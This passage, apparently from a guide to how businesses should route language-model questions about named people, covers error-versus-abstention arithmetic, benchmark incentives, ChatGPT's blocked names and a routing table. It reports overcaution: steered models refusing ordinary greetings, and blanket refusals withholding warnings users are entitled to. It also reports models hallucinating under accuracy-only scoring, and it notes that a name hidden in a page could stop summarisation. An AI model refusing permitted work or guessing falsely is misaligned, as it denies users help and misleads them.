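| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

o4-mini is 2 points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A business should prefer o4-mini only if a right answer is worth about 25 times the harm of a wrong one. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so a model that often declines isn't necessarily reliable when it does answer.

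To decide when an answer is better than none, a business also has to put a value on being right. If V is the value of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, q the chance of being right and c the cost of the answer, answering is better when

q × V > (1 − q) × H + c

The hypothetical strong model is right on 85% of the deferred queries about people and costs 2 cents per query. Using it is better than giving no answer only if a right answer is worth more than 20 cents when an error does $1 of harm, or more than about $17.70 when an error does $100 of harm. A right answer may be worth that much to a patient choosing a surgeon, but the patient can get it more safely from the register.

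Kalai and colleagues want tests to use similar arithmetic and to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a three-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a nine-point penalty only above 90%. A business can put a similar instruction in its prompts, but it has to test whether the model follows the instruction.

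*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, shows why sellers may hesitate to fix the problem. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if they judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so they would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

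Newer benchmarks directly test whether a model declines to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes one, AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have false premises, have several possible meanings or have answers that have changed since training. All three kinds resemble questions about Keller, who may share her name with another surgeon or have regained her licence last month. The paper also trains a model on prompts that each state the risk in one sentence, so that it can learn to decline more often when errors are more serious.

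*PhantomBench* (2026) reports AbstentionBench's finding that training a model to reason makes it worse at declining to answer. This may depend on the training, because OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that two early reasoning models declined more often than two ordinary ones. *PhantomBench* tests models on made-up concepts, and finds that how they respond to these predicts well how they respond to rare real ones. The invented people in a business's test set are therefore an easy way to see how a model handles questions about real people who rarely appear in its training data.

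### Names that ChatGPT would not write

A business can also stop false claims by blocking a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had in fact helped to expose the bribery. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

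A fixed block on a name takes little compute and stops even the errors a model makes confidently. But it matches only the text of the name, so it can't distinguish between people who share it. If 50 people have the same blocked name, protecting one of them makes the service worse for all 50. None of them can use the assistant to draft a letter that includes their own name, and a teacher can't use it to sort a class list containing that name. Someone could also hide the name in a web page to stop the assistant from summarising the page.

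The block can also fail to protect the person it is for, because a false answer about "the mayor who went to prison" may not include a name. If somebody complains about an error, the business should instead record who the person is, including their profession and town, and send questions about that person to a source or a reviewer. Other people with the same name can then use the service as before.

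### What silence costs

Refusing every question about misconduct would prevent false accusations, but it would also hide true ones. Regulators publish their decisions so that patients can find out whether a surgeon has lost her licence. If 100 of the invented business's 1,000 daily accusation queries concern surgeons a regulator has disciplined, a blanket refusal would deny 100 users a day a warning they were entitled to. It would also let politicians or companies suppress accurate reports about themselves by complaining.

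A refusal can harm the person it is meant to protect. If an assistant describes most surgeons' records but declines to discuss Keller's, users may conclude that she has something to hide. The assistant should therefore give the same kind of reply about every surgeon for whom it has no reliable record.

Making a model more cautious can also spoil its answers to ordinary questions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adjusting models' internal activity to make them withhold answers more often. The share of withheld answers rose from at most 44% to 88–98% on questions where declining was appropriate, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on ordinary conversational openers. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. A separate rule for risky questions avoids this side effect.

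A useful refusal tells the user what the system checked and where to look next. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as abstention if it admits ignorance or points out a problem in the question. In Keller's case, the system could reply that it found no reliable record of a licence decision, that one may still have been made, and that the user can check the regulator's register.

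### A destination for each kind of question

These choices suit the invented business's costs and error rates. A business whose strong model was very accurate, or that had no access to registers, would choose differently.

| Kind of named-person query | Example | Send it first to | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact about a well-known person | Where did this novelist grow up? | The strong model | A source |
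| Neutral fact about a moderately well-known person | Where did this surgeon train? | The strong model | A source |
| Neutral fact about an obscure person | When did this surgeon join the hospital? | A source, such as the hospital's website | No answer |
| Accusation that an official record can settle | Did Maria Keller lose her licence? | The regulator's register, shown directly | A person, then no answer with a link to the register |
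| Question that assumes an accusation | Why did Maria Keller lose her licence? | The register, to check the premise first | A person, then a reply that the premise is unconfirmed |
| Accusation with no official record | Did she bully her colleagues? | Reliable published reports, which the answer names | No answer |
| Name that several people share | Was Dr Keller ever suspended? | The user, to ask which Dr Keller | No answer |
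| Fact that may have changed recently | Is she allowed to operate now? | A current source, with the date of the search | A person |
| Question about someone who has reported an error | Any question about that person's record | A source, with a person to check the answer | No answer, without blocking the name |
| Private detail | What is her home address? | No answer | No answer |
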